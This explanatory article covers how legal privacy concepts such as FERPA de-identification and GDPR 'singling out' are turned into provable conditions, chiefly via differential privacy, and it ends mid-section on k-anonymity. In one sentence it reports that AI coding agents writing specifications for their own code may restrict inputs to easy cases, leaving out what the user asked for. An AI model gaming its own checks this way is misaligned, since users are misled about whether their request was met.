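# Translating legal and normative concepts into formal specifications for AI behavior

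## What is a formal specification, and what is differential privacy?

Laws and moral rules depend on words such as "identifiable", "harm", "consent" and "honest", which people apply by judgment. A computer can act only on conditions that someone has stated exactly. Translating a legal or normative concept into a formal specification means writing such a condition, exact enough that someone can check, by proof or with a program, whether a system meets it.

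The longest-running attempt concerns privacy. In 2006 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a mathematical definition of privacy called differential privacy. Since then, computer scientists and lawyers have tried to work out how it relates to privacy laws, including FERPA, which covers US student records, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Title 13, the US law that keeps census answers confidential.

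### Rules, standards and open texture

Legal scholars sort legal commands into rules, which fix the test for compliance in advance, and standards, which leave the test to later judgment. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference with traffic law. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, so a driver going 70 has broken it whatever the circumstances. A law that drivers go "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, so a judge has to consider the road, the traffic and the weather before deciding whether a driver broke it.

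Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that rules and standards differ partly in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while adjudicators decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write and less to apply. It can also be both too broad and too narrow. For example, a 65 mph limit catches a driver who is rushing a sick friend to hospital on an empty road, but allows another to do 60 in thick fog.

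Most laws fall somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard, and they can shift toward either one. Korobkin imagines a standard requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. If a court holds that an apartment without heat is not habitable, and later courts rely on that holding, lack of heat settles a case by itself, although judges may still weigh leaks and insects case by case. A speed limit can also come to work as a standard if judges excuse enough speeding drivers. A programmer could write the pure 65 mph limit as a line of code, but to encode "reasonable", the programmer would first have to make the choices that the legislature left to the judge.

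Even a rule contains general words, and these can fail to settle a case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this property open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives his definition roughly as follows: a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's use so far nor the facts about the object determine whether the term applies.

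The 1951 British case Garner v Burr, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, is an example. The Road Traffic Act of 1930 required vehicles on the road to have pneumatic tires. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it along a road with his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, because the regulations served partly to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage.

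A more exact dictionary would not have prevented this disagreement in the courts, which is why Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. A drafter can make "tall" precise by stipulating that a man is tall at 1.835 meters or more, to use Shapiro and Roberts's figure. But a drafter can't settle the case of wheeled chicken coops this way without thinking of them in advance.

### What a proof establishes

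A formal specification is a condition on a system's behavior, stated exactly enough that a proof or program can determine whether it holds. The condition is machine-checkable if a program or proof checker can do this without human judgment about what the words mean. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) distinguishes several forms of checking by how much they cover. Tests try a finite number of inputs, runtime checks examine every run that happens, and a proof covers every possible input.

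Security researchers want proofs that cover even attacks nobody has invented yet. They formally define an adversary, a hypothetical attacker with specified knowledge, powers and a goal, and then prove that no attacker who fits the definition can succeed. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) stresses that such a proof holds only under the assumptions of the model. The proof does not cover an attacker who has a power that the model omits.

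A program can also meet its specification and still be wrong for its purpose, because the specification was wrong. Software engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines verification as the attempt to make sure that a product meets its specification, and validation as the attempt to make sure that it is the right product for its purpose. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, warn that formal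 proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

Verification does not reveal when validation has failed. Amster and colleagues took 182 altered textbook programs from an existing benchmark in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In each program, the formal contract no longer matched the English description, yet all 182 passed the verifier. The benchmark's makers had designed them to pass, so the result shows that a successful proof does not rule out a mismatch, not how often programmers make this mistake. Expert readers overlook it too. Lahiri describes a specification that the AI model GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but it required only that every item in the output occur in both arrays and that no item repeat, so an empty list satisfies it, just as in the sorting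 example. The problem can get worse when an AI agent writes the specification for its own code because, as *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) points out, restricting the inputs to an easy case can leave out the behavior that the user requested.

For ordinary software, the user ultimately decides whether a specification is right. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user wants 1, 2, 3, 4 and another wants 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed, and the only way to find out is to ask. A statute has no single user to ask. Many legislators voted for it, perhaps for different reasons, and the courts that interpret it can disagree, as they did about the chicken coop. Anyone who formalizes a legal norm therefore has to argue that the formal version fits it.

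### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Because a vague norm has no exact boundary, an exact condition will rarely match it. A drafter can still write a stricter condition that guarantees the norm is met, or a looser one that anything meeting the norm must satisfy.

Anything that meets a sufficient condition for a norm complies with the norm, though some things that fail the condition may comply too. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, contains such a condition. Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, describes two ways a publisher can treat health data as de-identified under the law. The first is a standard, under which an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. The second is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, provided that the publisher does not actually know of a way to identify people from what remains. A publisher who uses the list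 does not have to show that the risk is small, but may have to delete details that an expert would have allowed.

Anything that complies with a norm meets its necessary conditions, but something can meet a necessary condition and still violate the norm. After the court's ruling, heat is a necessary condition of a habitable apartment. A landlord who doesn't provide heat has certainly broken the law, but one who does may still have broken it because the roof leaks. Likewise, "output in increasing order" is necessary but not sufficient for sorting.

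The choice depends on what the user of the test wants to prove. A company that wants to show compliance needs a sufficient condition, while someone who wants to show that a technique falls short of the law needs a necessary one, which can be deliberately lenient. Nissim and his colleagues used the second approach for "singling out", the GDPR's term for one way of identifying a person. They wrote a condition that is probably weaker than what the regulation requires, so that a technique that fails it must also fail the legal requirement. A technique that passes may or may not meet the legal requirement.

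Researchers who evaluate software specifications measure the same two gaps under other names. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid program, which makes it a necessary condition for correctness, and complete if it rejects every incorrect program, which makes it a sufficient one.

### The definition of differential privacy

A company with 25 employees announces that its average salary is $500,000. It hires a 26th person, Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can now compute Rick's salary as 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000. Neither announcement named him or revealed his salary by itself. In *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) use this example to argue that publishing exact figures cannot protect people once the figures accumulate, and that protection therefore requires randomness.

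Differential privacy makes the required randomness precise. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces a partly random output. Let x and x′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, any given result is almost as likely without a particular person's data as with it. In some versions of the definition, the two datasets differ by adding or removing one record, and in others by changing one. The inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped, so it limits the difference in both directions.

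The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which practitioners usually set far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset. When δ is zero, practitioners call the guarantee pure differential privacy. In that case, an ε of 0.1 lets the probability of a result change by a factor of at most about 1.1, and an ε of 1 by a factor of at most about 2.7. If ε is also zero, the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but has no statistical use.

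The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has unlimited computing power, knows exactly how the procedure works, and has any other information about the people in the data, including information that becomes public years later.

Differential privacy protects less than many people expect. Fioretto and colleagues describe a smoker who takes part in a medical study in the early 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer, who knows that he smokes, raises his premium. The study has hurt him, but under differential privacy it has not violated his privacy, because the researchers would have reached the same finding without his record. The baseline for comparison is the world in which he stayed out of the study. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, list this among the points where the definition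 conflicts with common ideas of privacy. If a published statistic shows that most residents of a district belong to one racial group, a reader may guess a particular resident's race with high confidence. Differential privacy does not prevent that guess, and a definition that did would rule out most statistical research.

### Randomized response

The oldest example of a differentially private procedure is randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965, four decades before differential privacy was defined. It is a way to ask survey questions that people might not want to answer honestly. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The respondent answers truthfully half the time and matches the truth by chance in half of the remaining cases, so the recorded answer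 is true with probability 3/4.

The probability of a recorded "yes" is 3/4 for a person who has the sensitive trait and 1/4 for a person who does not, a ratio of 3. For a recorded "no", the ratio is 1/3. Neither answer is more than three times as likely under one truth as under the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on what an observer can learn. Suppose the observer began with a 1% suspicion that she has the trait, or odds of 1 to 99. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 99, and the suspicion rises to about 2.9%. This answer cannot raise it further, however clever the observer is. An observer who began at 50% would move to 75%. Differential privacy limits how much a belief changes relative to where it started, not where it ends up. Nanayakkara and Hullman note that many people find it more natural to care about the absolute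 level, and that a large relative increase may matter little if the risk was tiny to begin with.

The researcher can still estimate how common the trait is despite the false answers. If 200 of 1,000 respondents have the trait, the researcher should expect about 150 "yes" answers from them and 200 from the other 800, or 350 in all (35%). To estimate the share with the trait, the researcher subtracts the 25% of "yes" answers that would appear if nobody had it and doubles the remaining 10%, which gives 20%. Chance typically moves that estimate by a little under 3 percentage points, and by less in a larger survey.

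Randomized response protects people even from the organization that collects the data. If respondents trust the collector, it can keep accurate records and add noise only to the published statistics, which reduces accuracy much less. For a count of people, a standard method adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. At ε = 0.5, the published count is off by 2 on average, which is negligible for a city's population but large for a table cell that counts three people.

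### Post-processing and composition

Two properties make the definition practical to build with, and both follow from the inequality alone, whatever the procedure.

Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, which means that further computation on a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. An analyst can round the figures, combine them with a voter register or feed them to an AI model, and the same ε applies.

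The other is composition, which describes how guarantees combine across several releases. If one procedure has guarantee ε₁ and another has ε₂, publishing both outputs has a guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂, because the two probability ratios multiply, and multiplying e^ε₁ by e^ε₂ adds the exponents. So if a researcher asks the same person the same question ten times, with fresh coin flips each time, the total ε is up to 10 ln 3, or about 11. The likelihood ratio can then reach 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and ten "yes" answers in a row would raise the observer's suspicion from 1% to 99.8%. The procedure is still technically differentially private, but ε is so large that the guarantee provides little protection.

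The ε values also add up across people. A procedure with guarantee ε for one person has guarantee 4ε for a household of four. An organization can therefore track its total privacy loss and set a limit in advance, which practitioners call a privacy budget. The size of the budget is a policy decision that cannot be derived from the mathematics.

### A property of the procedure, not of the output

Differential privacy is a condition on a procedure, so nobody can verify it from a single output. The survey sheet marked "yes" looks the same whether the respondent flipped coins or told the truth, and a published count of 412 may be exact or noisy. The definition limits how much the probabilities of all possible outputs would shift if one person's data changed, but the reader of a release sees only one random draw. To check a claim of differential privacy, an examiner has to look at the algorithm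 and the code that runs it. Chong and colleagues list several software tools that enforce or verify the property for programs, so in that sense it is machine-checkable.

Differential privacy limits a ratio of probabilities, and with a large ε it limits the ratio only loosely. Buyers of privacy software can easily overlook this. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its product will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, a promise the definition does not support. NIST's guide to judging such claims is Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025).

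Unlike differential privacy, the older definition k-anonymity is one that anyone can check by looking at the output. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the medical records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers, but with sex, ZIP code and date of birth. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter register for $20. Six people in Cambridge shared Governor William Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code, so she was able to identify his medical records. In 1998 Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity as a remedy. A table is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their listed identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others.

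Nissim illustrates the idea with four invented patients. The arrows in this version of his table show what the publisher changes before release.

| Patient | ZIP code | Age | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23456 | 55 → removed | F | COVID |
| 2 | 23456 | 42 → removed | F | COVID |
| 3 | 12345 → 12340–12349 | 30 → 30–39 | M → removed | Cystic fibrosis → lung disease |
| 4 | 12346 → 12340–12349 | 33 → 30–39 | F → removed | Asthma → lung disease |

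After the changes, patient 1 looks like patient 2 and patient 3 looks like patient 4, so the table is 2-anonymous. A program can confirm this by counting matching rows.

A neighbor who knows that a woman from ZIP code 23456 is in the data can still learn from the table that she has COVID, without knowing which row is hers. K-anonymity also fails under composition. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, a woman named Marcia appears in a 4-anonymous table of state employees and in a 4-anonymous table of a credit-advice company's customers. Her age group and ZIP region match four rows in each table, but only one credit score, 613, appears in both sets of four rows, so anyone who knows that she is in both tables can infer that the score is hers.

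The k-anonymity specification is as precise as differential privacy and much easier to check. It fails at validation, because looking like k − 1 other people in one table turned out to be a poor substitute for what people wanted when they asked not to be identifiable.

### The same problem for AI developers

Companies that build AI models face a version of this problem because their rules for model behavior use words such as "harm" and "honesty". These rules are standards in Korobkin's sense, and they also have open texture, because users make requests that the companies never imagined. A developer who wants to prove that a model follows such a rule, or to have a program check it, needs an exact condition and an argument that the condition matches the word's meaning.

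Differential privacy became exact because its inventors settled questions that the word "privacy" leaves open, including what the attacker knows and which alternative world to use as the baseline. The word "harm" leaves similar questions open. If a model explains to a stranger how a common door lock works, and the stranger later breaks into a house, the model may have contributed to the burglary when the baseline is a model that refused, but it may have changed nothing when the baseline is a world where the stranger found the same explanation in a library book. Someone has to choose between these baselines before a program can check for harm.

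## How was a US student privacy law turned into a provable condition?

Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, wrote a mathematical condition intended to be at least as strict as the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which covers US student records. In *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, they defended the choices they made in translating the law and proved that every differentially private computation meets the condition.

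FERPA applies to schools, colleges and education agencies that receive money from the US Department of Education. They generally need written consent from a parent, or from a student aged 18 or over, before they disclose personally identifiable information from the student's records. They do not need consent to publish "directory information", such as names, addresses and dates of birth, if they have told families in advance and let them opt out. They also do not need consent to release de-identified data, which is data from which they have removed all personally identifiable information. Schools rely on this exception when they publish statistics.

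Schools have no fixed test for whether data is de-identified. When the Department of Education revised its rules, it explained in the Federal Register (2008) that it could not name a method that would always be enough, because that depends on the dataset and on what other data people could link to it. Many states instead used minimum group sizes. Nissim and colleagues report that 39 states had a minimum of 10 students around 2010, although the department does not accept a minimum group size as sufficient in every case.

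### The five steps

*Privacy Law & DP*, a set of Harvard course slides by Honaker, Nanayakkara and Vadhan (2025), describes the method in five steps: pick a basic concept that the law uses, analyze it legally, model it mathematically, check that the model agrees with the legal analysis, and compare the model with a mathematical definition such as differential privacy. Vadhan also co-wrote the 2018 article. For FERPA, the concept is de-identification, which the researchers treat as a computation that takes in student records and produces something a school may publish. The theorem comes in the last step, so a lawyer who rejects the conclusion would have to find the fault in an earlier one.

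The legal analysis first had to address whether FERPA covers statistics, since a table of totals names nobody. Nissim and colleagues concede that some legal scholars would say it does not, but they assume that it does, partly because the regulation defines disclosure as communicating identifiable information "by any means", and partly because the Department of Education treats some statistics as identifying. For example, a school may not publish figures on penalties for cheating if the local media have already identified the only student it punished.

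A table can also reveal information to the people counted in it. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from federal guidance, ten students who are learning English take a test, and the school reports that five scored "below basic", four "basic" and one "proficient". Monifa, the proficient student, now knows that her friend Farid and the other eight all scored below her.

### The adversary in the regulation

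A security proof needs a description of the adversary. FERPA does not give one, but Nissim and colleagues found one implied by its definition of personally identifiable information. Besides names and Social Security numbers, the definition covers information that would allow "a reasonable person in the school community" without "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances" to identify a student with reasonable certainty. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, had the same wording in August 2026.

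The authors model this hypothetical person as an attacker. She knows a good deal about the students, including anything in the directory, because she belongs to the school community. She lacks personal knowledge of the circumstances, so the authors use probabilities to express her uncertainty about the students' private information. They put no limit on her skill or computing power, since the department had explained that "reasonable person" did not refer to technical ability, and they assume nothing about her motives. However, she can only analyze what the school publishes and cannot break into its computers.

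The department's guidance shows how hard it is to say what the "reasonable person" knows. In one example, people at a high school know which student brought a gun to class, but the rest of the town does not. The district may not disclose that it suspended a student for bringing a gun, because a reasonable person at the school could identify the student.

In another example, it is not generally known that any student at a school is HIV-positive. The department would let the school reveal that it had suspended its only HIV-positive student, even though someone who knew about the diagnosis would learn about the suspension. Nissim and colleagues point out that anyone who knew whom the school had suspended would also learn that this student has HIV, which is far more sensitive. They doubt that the department intended to allow that.

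The guidance also conflicts on who belongs to the school community. In the gun example, the department counted teachers, coaches and volunteers among the people who might recognize the student. But in the U.S. Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2012) on disclosure avoidance, a department contractor advised schools to leave these people out because they presumably have inside knowledge. Nissim and colleagues expect a court would give more weight to the department's 2008 explanation, but they did not want their result to depend on that.

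### Taking the stricter reading

They chose the strictest reading wherever the regulation allowed several. A computation that protects privacy under the strictest reading also protects it under the milder ones, so the result holds even if lawyers disagree about which is correct.

They illustrate the problem with Social Security numbers, which FERPA bars schools from releasing. A school clearly may not publish all nine digits of a student's number, but the regulation does not settle whether it may publish three, four or five. Regulators sometimes answer such questions with a cutoff. Under HIPAA's list-based method, for instance, a publisher may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. A researcher could propose a similar cutoff for FERPA, but another expert could dispute it and a later court could reject it. The strictest reading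 bars a school from revealing anything about the number, so a school that follows it complies with whatever cutoff a court adopts.

The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the US Department of Education, describes the goal as publishing results that "do not allow someone to learn information about a specific student". Nissim and colleagues note that this sentence arguably implies differential privacy by itself. They passed up this easier argument because it would fail for anyone who read FERPA differently.

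### The game

Cryptographers often define security through an imaginary game, and the paper defines student privacy the same way. An attacker plays against a referee who holds the data.

1. The attacker chooses the directory information for every student. For each student she also chooses a probability distribution that describes her beliefs about the student's private information. Finally, she names one student as her target and one question about that student, such as whether Bill passed an exam.
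2. The referee creates a database by drawing each student's private information at random from the attacker's distributions.
3. The referee runs the school's computation on the database and shows the attacker the result.
4. The attacker answers her question about the target, and wins if she is right.

The definition lets the attacker choose what the school's directory contains, although no real attacker could. It does this because schools differ in what they include, and a guarantee that holds for every possible directory also holds for the real one. Giving an attacker more information does not necessarily make the test stricter, since it also improves the guess she could make without the school's statistics. The guarantee also covers poorly informed attackers because it must hold for every choice the attacker could make.

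The probability distributions can describe general knowledge about a school. The authors imagine a district with two schools, Abington and Bragdon, and an attacker who knows how family income and math scores go together at each:

| School | Low-income, at least proficient | Low-income, below proficient | Other students, at least proficient | Other students, below proficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
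| Abington | 60.1% | 34.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Bragdon | 26.0% | 14.0% | 59.0% | 1.0% |

If the attacker knows only that Alice attends Abington, she believes there is a 95% chance that Alice comes from a low-income family and a 35% chance that Alice scored below proficient. A distribution can also describe knowledge about one person. If the attacker knows that Ashley's mother is a mathematics professor, she can give Ashley a higher chance of passing.

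Her question can be about any feature of the private information. If a student scored 54 out of 100 and she works out only that he failed, she still wins. She also wins if she works out a single digit of a Social Security number.

### The definition and the theorem

An attacker will sometimes win by luck. At Abington, she could guess that Alice is proficient and be right 65% of the time without seeing any statistics. The authors therefore compare the game with a second version, in which the attacker makes the same choices but never sees the computation's result. A computation preserves privacy if, for every attacker who sees the result, some attacker with the same prior knowledge does almost as well without it. If the attacker without the result wins with probability p, the attacker with the result may win with probability at most

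p × (1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, the result can raise a 65% chance of guessing correctly about Alice to at most 65.65%, and a 10% chance of guessing one random digit to at most 10.1%.

The allowance is a multiple of p because adding a fixed amount would protect rare traits poorly. If one student in 10,000 has some condition, an attacker who guesses that a particular student has it is right 0.01% of the time. Adding 0.01 to that probability would raise it to about 1%, a hundredfold increase. Multiplying it by 1.01 would raise it only to 0.0101%.

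Nissim and colleagues prove that every differentially private computation meets this definition. They start with the game in which the attacker doesn't see the computation's result, change it step by step into the game in which the attacker does, and check how much each change could help them.

In the game where she sees nothing, her chance of winning stays the same if the referee also runs the computation on a copy of the database without the target's record and keeps the result secret. Seeing that result would not help her either, because the referee drew the other students' information independently of the target's. She could have made an equally useful result herself by inventing classmates from the distributions she already knows and running the computation on them.

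In the last change, the referee runs the computation on the full database, including the target's record. Only this step can help her. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and therefore of any guess she bases on the output. So

Pr[she wins with the result] ≤ e^ε × Pr[she wins without it],

and for small ε, e^ε is approximately 1 + ε.

The department's examples can serve as a check on the model. An attacker might know which student the school suspended and think there is a 50% chance that this student has HIV. If the school announces that it has suspended its only HIV-positive student, her chance of guessing the student's HIV status correctly rises from 50% to 100%, so the announcement fails the model's test. The gun announcement also fails, for an attacker who knows who brought the gun but is unsure whether the school suspended that student.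 The department would forbid only the gun announcement, but this difference is expected because the model is deliberately strict.

### Objections

The proof works only because it wrongly assumes that students' records are independent, so that the other students' records contain no information about the target. For example, if one identical twin has a learning disability, the other is more likely to have it, and a member of the school community would probably know who the twins are. The attacker that FERPA implies therefore has knowledge that the model leaves out.

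Nissim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that researchers could extend the model to small groups. For twins, differential privacy already provides a weaker guarantee of 2ε. Connections across a whole class are harder, such as when everyone knows that Alfred had the top score. Nissim and colleagues cite a proof that no useful release can protect against an attacker with arbitrary knowledge of such connections, and other work showing that guarantees are possible when the connections are limited.

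According to the paper, not all of its modeling decisions were fully conservative. One concession is that the attacker's beliefs are always accurate, because the referee draws the data from the attacker's own distributions. Suppose a real classmate wrongly believes that each student had a 99% chance of failing an exam, and the school then reports that 97% passed. She is now almost sure that any given student passed. A strict reader of FERPA might call that "reasonable certainty", but the model does not count it as a breach. The paper's defense is that if correcting a badly mistaken belief counted as a breach, a school could publish no useful statistics at all. This is a good reason to accept the concession, but it rests on a judgment about what the law should permit, which the theorem does not establish.

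The attacker also has to name her target before she sees the result, whereas a data broker would look at the result first and then pick whichever student it exposed. Suppose a district of 10,000 students publishes the full record of one student chosen at random. For a trait that half the students have, this raises the chance of guessing correctly about a student named in advance only from 50% to 50.005%, but the broker always gets one student's full record. The basic game also covers only one release, while the regulation requires schools to consider "single or multiple releases". The article sketches games for attackers who choose their target afterward and for multiple releases. It reports that differential privacy meets these stronger definitions too, but omits the detailed proofs.

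Taken literally, "every differentially private computation" includes one with ε = 10, which hardly limits the attacker. The theorem supports a claim of compliance only after someone has decided how small ε must be, and FERPA does not set a limit. Nissim and colleagues compare this choice to the 5% threshold that statisticians often use, which came from practice and convention. They propose starting with a value that matches the protection current best practices are intended to give, and leave the details to later work. Until a regulator or court accepts a value, a school can prove that it meets the model at its chosen ε, but not that this ε is low enough for FERPA.

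No court has ruled on the model, and a case may take a long time to reach one. As the department noted in the Federal Register, parents and students cannot sue a school for violating FERPA. They can complain to the department, which can withhold federal money from a school with a policy or practice of violations. The authors claim only that a school using differential privacy can be highly confident that its risk of being found in violation is very low.

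The department refused to approve any general method because, it said, nobody can judge a method without examining the other data that people might link to a release. That reason does not apply in the same way to differential privacy, which limits what a release adds no matter what other data exists. This is a reasonable answer to the refusal, but the department would still have to accept it.

Some lawful releases fail the model's privacy condition, including a practice that federal guidance recommends. Suppose Siobhan is the only student in a class of 41 who scores at the proficient level. If the school reports the exact percentage, she learns that none of her classmates did. The National Center for Education Statistics recommends reporting "less than 5%" instead, which could mean one student or two, so Siobhan can't be certain.

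The attacker in the game can know more than Siobhan does. Suppose the attacker knows that exactly two of Bill's 40 classmates were proficient and thinks there is a 50% chance that Bill was too. If he was, the true figure is three out of 41, or 7.3%, and the school will not print "less than 5%". The attacker can therefore tell from the report whether Bill was proficient, so the recommended practice fails the test. If the school switched to differential privacy with ε = 0.5, the average error of 2 would be twice the true count in Siobhan's class, which could make the statistic useless.

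Nissim and colleagues reply that they never claimed differential privacy is necessary under FERPA. Someone who wants to defend a more accurate but less protective technique can derive a weaker model from the same regulation and argue for it, and others can then compare the two models' assumptions. But a school can't use this theorem to find out whether its current tables are legal. Honaker and colleagues note that the later work on the GDPR looked for a necessary condition instead.

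## How was the GDPR's "singling out" defined mathematically?

For FERPA, researchers wrote a condition strict enough to guarantee compliance. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) instead gives a lenient, necessary condition that any technique for anonymizing personal data should meet.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong interest in what counts as anonymous. Data is anonymous if it does not relate to an "identified or identifiable" person. Recital 26, one of the explanatory remarks that accompany the regulation's articles, says that deciding whether someone is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". The GDPR does not define singling out or mention it anywhere else.

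The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection, explained the idea in two opinions. In 2007 it wrote that a person is identified when something distinguishes them from everyone else in a group. A description such as "the man wearing a black suit" may be enough, even without a name. Whether a detail identifies someone also depends on the group. A common surname will not pick out one person in a whole country, but it probably will in a classroom. In 2014 the Working Party wrote that singling out happens when someone can pick out the records that identify a person in a dataset. It cited a dataset of people's movements, without names, in which four points, each a time and a place, were enough to pick out 95% of the people.

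### Why no technique can prevent isolation

The obvious reading of these opinions is that a release is safe if nobody can use it to write a description that fits exactly one person in the dataset. Cohen and Nissim say that such a description isolates that person. They represent the description as a predicate, a function that returns 1 for a record that fits and 0 for one that does not. They apply the predicate to the original records because the published output may be a map or a list of averages, with no rows to match.

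No technique can meet this requirement. Suppose a company holds records on 365 random people, and every birthday is equally common. An attacker who has seen none of the data writes down "born on March 15". This isolates someone if exactly one of the 365 people has that birthday. The chance that a particular person has it and the other 364 do not is 1/365 × (364/365)^364. Any of the 365 people could be the one, so the total chance is

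365 × 1/365 × (364/365)^364 ≈ 0.37.

The attacker succeeds about 37% of the time even if the company publishes nothing, and the size of the dataset hardly matters. For n people, a description that fits one person in n isolates someone with a probability close to 1/e (about 37%). The attacker doesn't need to know which traits are common. If the records vary enough, she can use a hash function, which turns each record into a random-looking number, and describe her target as any record whose number falls in the lowest 1/n of the range.

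### Weight and baseline

Calling a release unsafe only if it lets an attacker isolate someone more than 37% of the time would be too weak a test. A company could publish one person's full record with probability 20%, publish nothing otherwise, and still pass.

Cohen and Nissim instead compare each description with others that are equally specific. The weight of a predicate is the probability that it fits a random member of the population. "Born on March 15" has a weight of 1/365. "Born on March 15, vegan, Dutch-speaking and a concert pianist" has a weight close to zero. An attacker who chooses a predicate of weight w without seeing the release isolates one of n people with probability

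n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1).

This probability is the baseline. In a dataset of 365 people, it is 37% for a weight of 1 in 365, about 1% for a weight of 1 in 36,500, and about 1 in 2.7 million for a weight of 1 in a billion. If an attacker who has seen the release isolates someone 10% of the time with descriptions as specific as the vegan pianist, the release must have helped her, because the baseline for such specific descriptions is far below 10%. This is true even though 10% is lower than the 37% baseline for a weight of 1 in 365.

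An attacker predicate singles out when she uses a release to isolate someone with a very specific predicate much more often than the baseline allows. In the simplified version that Nissim gives, a technique M is secure if, for every attacker and every population,

Pr[the attacker's predicate has negligible weight and isolates a record] is negligible.

"Negligible" means that the quantity shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the dataset size n grows. The definition therefore describes how a technique behaves as datasets grow, so applying it to a single dataset requires choosing numerical limits. The full definition also covers very broad predicates, which, like very narrow ones, rarely isolate anyone by chance, but Cohen and Nissim are unsure what an attacker would gain from them.

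The definition is lenient mainly because it assumes the records are independent random draws from a population and gives the attacker no outside information about the people in the dataset. Real attackers often have such information, as Sweeney did when she bought the Cambridge voter register. A technique said to anonymize any data against any attacker must also work in this easy case.

In other respects the definition is strict, since the attacker may know the population's whole distribution and have unlimited computing power. That could undermine the argument that the condition is necessary, because the GDPR covers only means of identifying a person that someone is reasonably likely to use. But Cohen and Nissim's attack on k-anonymity works without either advantage.

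### Why differential privacy passes

Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents predicate singling out. The proof relies on a connection to overfitting, which happens when a statistical model fits the data it was built from much better than it fits new data from the same population. A predicate that singles someone out overfits in a similar way, because it matches a much larger share of the dataset than of the population. In a dataset of 1,000 people, it matches one person in 1,000, but it would match perhaps one in a billion in the population.

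To see why differential privacy rules this out, imagine replacing one person's record with a stranger's before the computation runs. The attacker's predicate now contains no information about the person who left, so it fits that person with probability w, as it would anyone else. Putting the real record back can raise this probability to at most e^ε × w + δ, by the definition of differential privacy. There are n people whom the predicate could fit, so

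Pr[the predicate isolates someone] ≤ n × (e^ε × w + δ).

With 1,000 people, ε = 1, δ = 0 and a weight of one in a billion, the attacker succeeds at most 2.7 times in a million, compared with a baseline of one in a million.

The theorem holds for any fixed ε, because a negligible probability multiplied by a constant is still negligible. But with ε = 10, the limit in this example rises to 2.2%, or 22,000 times the baseline. As with FERPA, the theorem does not determine how small ε has to be in practice.

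A technique can also pass without being differentially private. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its 1,000 patients who have diabetes. An attacker who hasn't seen the number could guess it from the 1,001 possible values, with at least a 1 in 1,001 chance of being right. Seeing the number can therefore multiply her chance of singling out a patient by at most 1,001. For a predicate with a weight of one in a billion, that chance is then at most about 0.1%.

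### Why k-anonymity fails

A k-anonymous table still describes each group of matching people, and publishers try to keep those descriptions detailed so the data remains useful. With many columns, a group's description may fit almost nobody outside the dataset. The attacker then only has to separate one member of the group from the rest.

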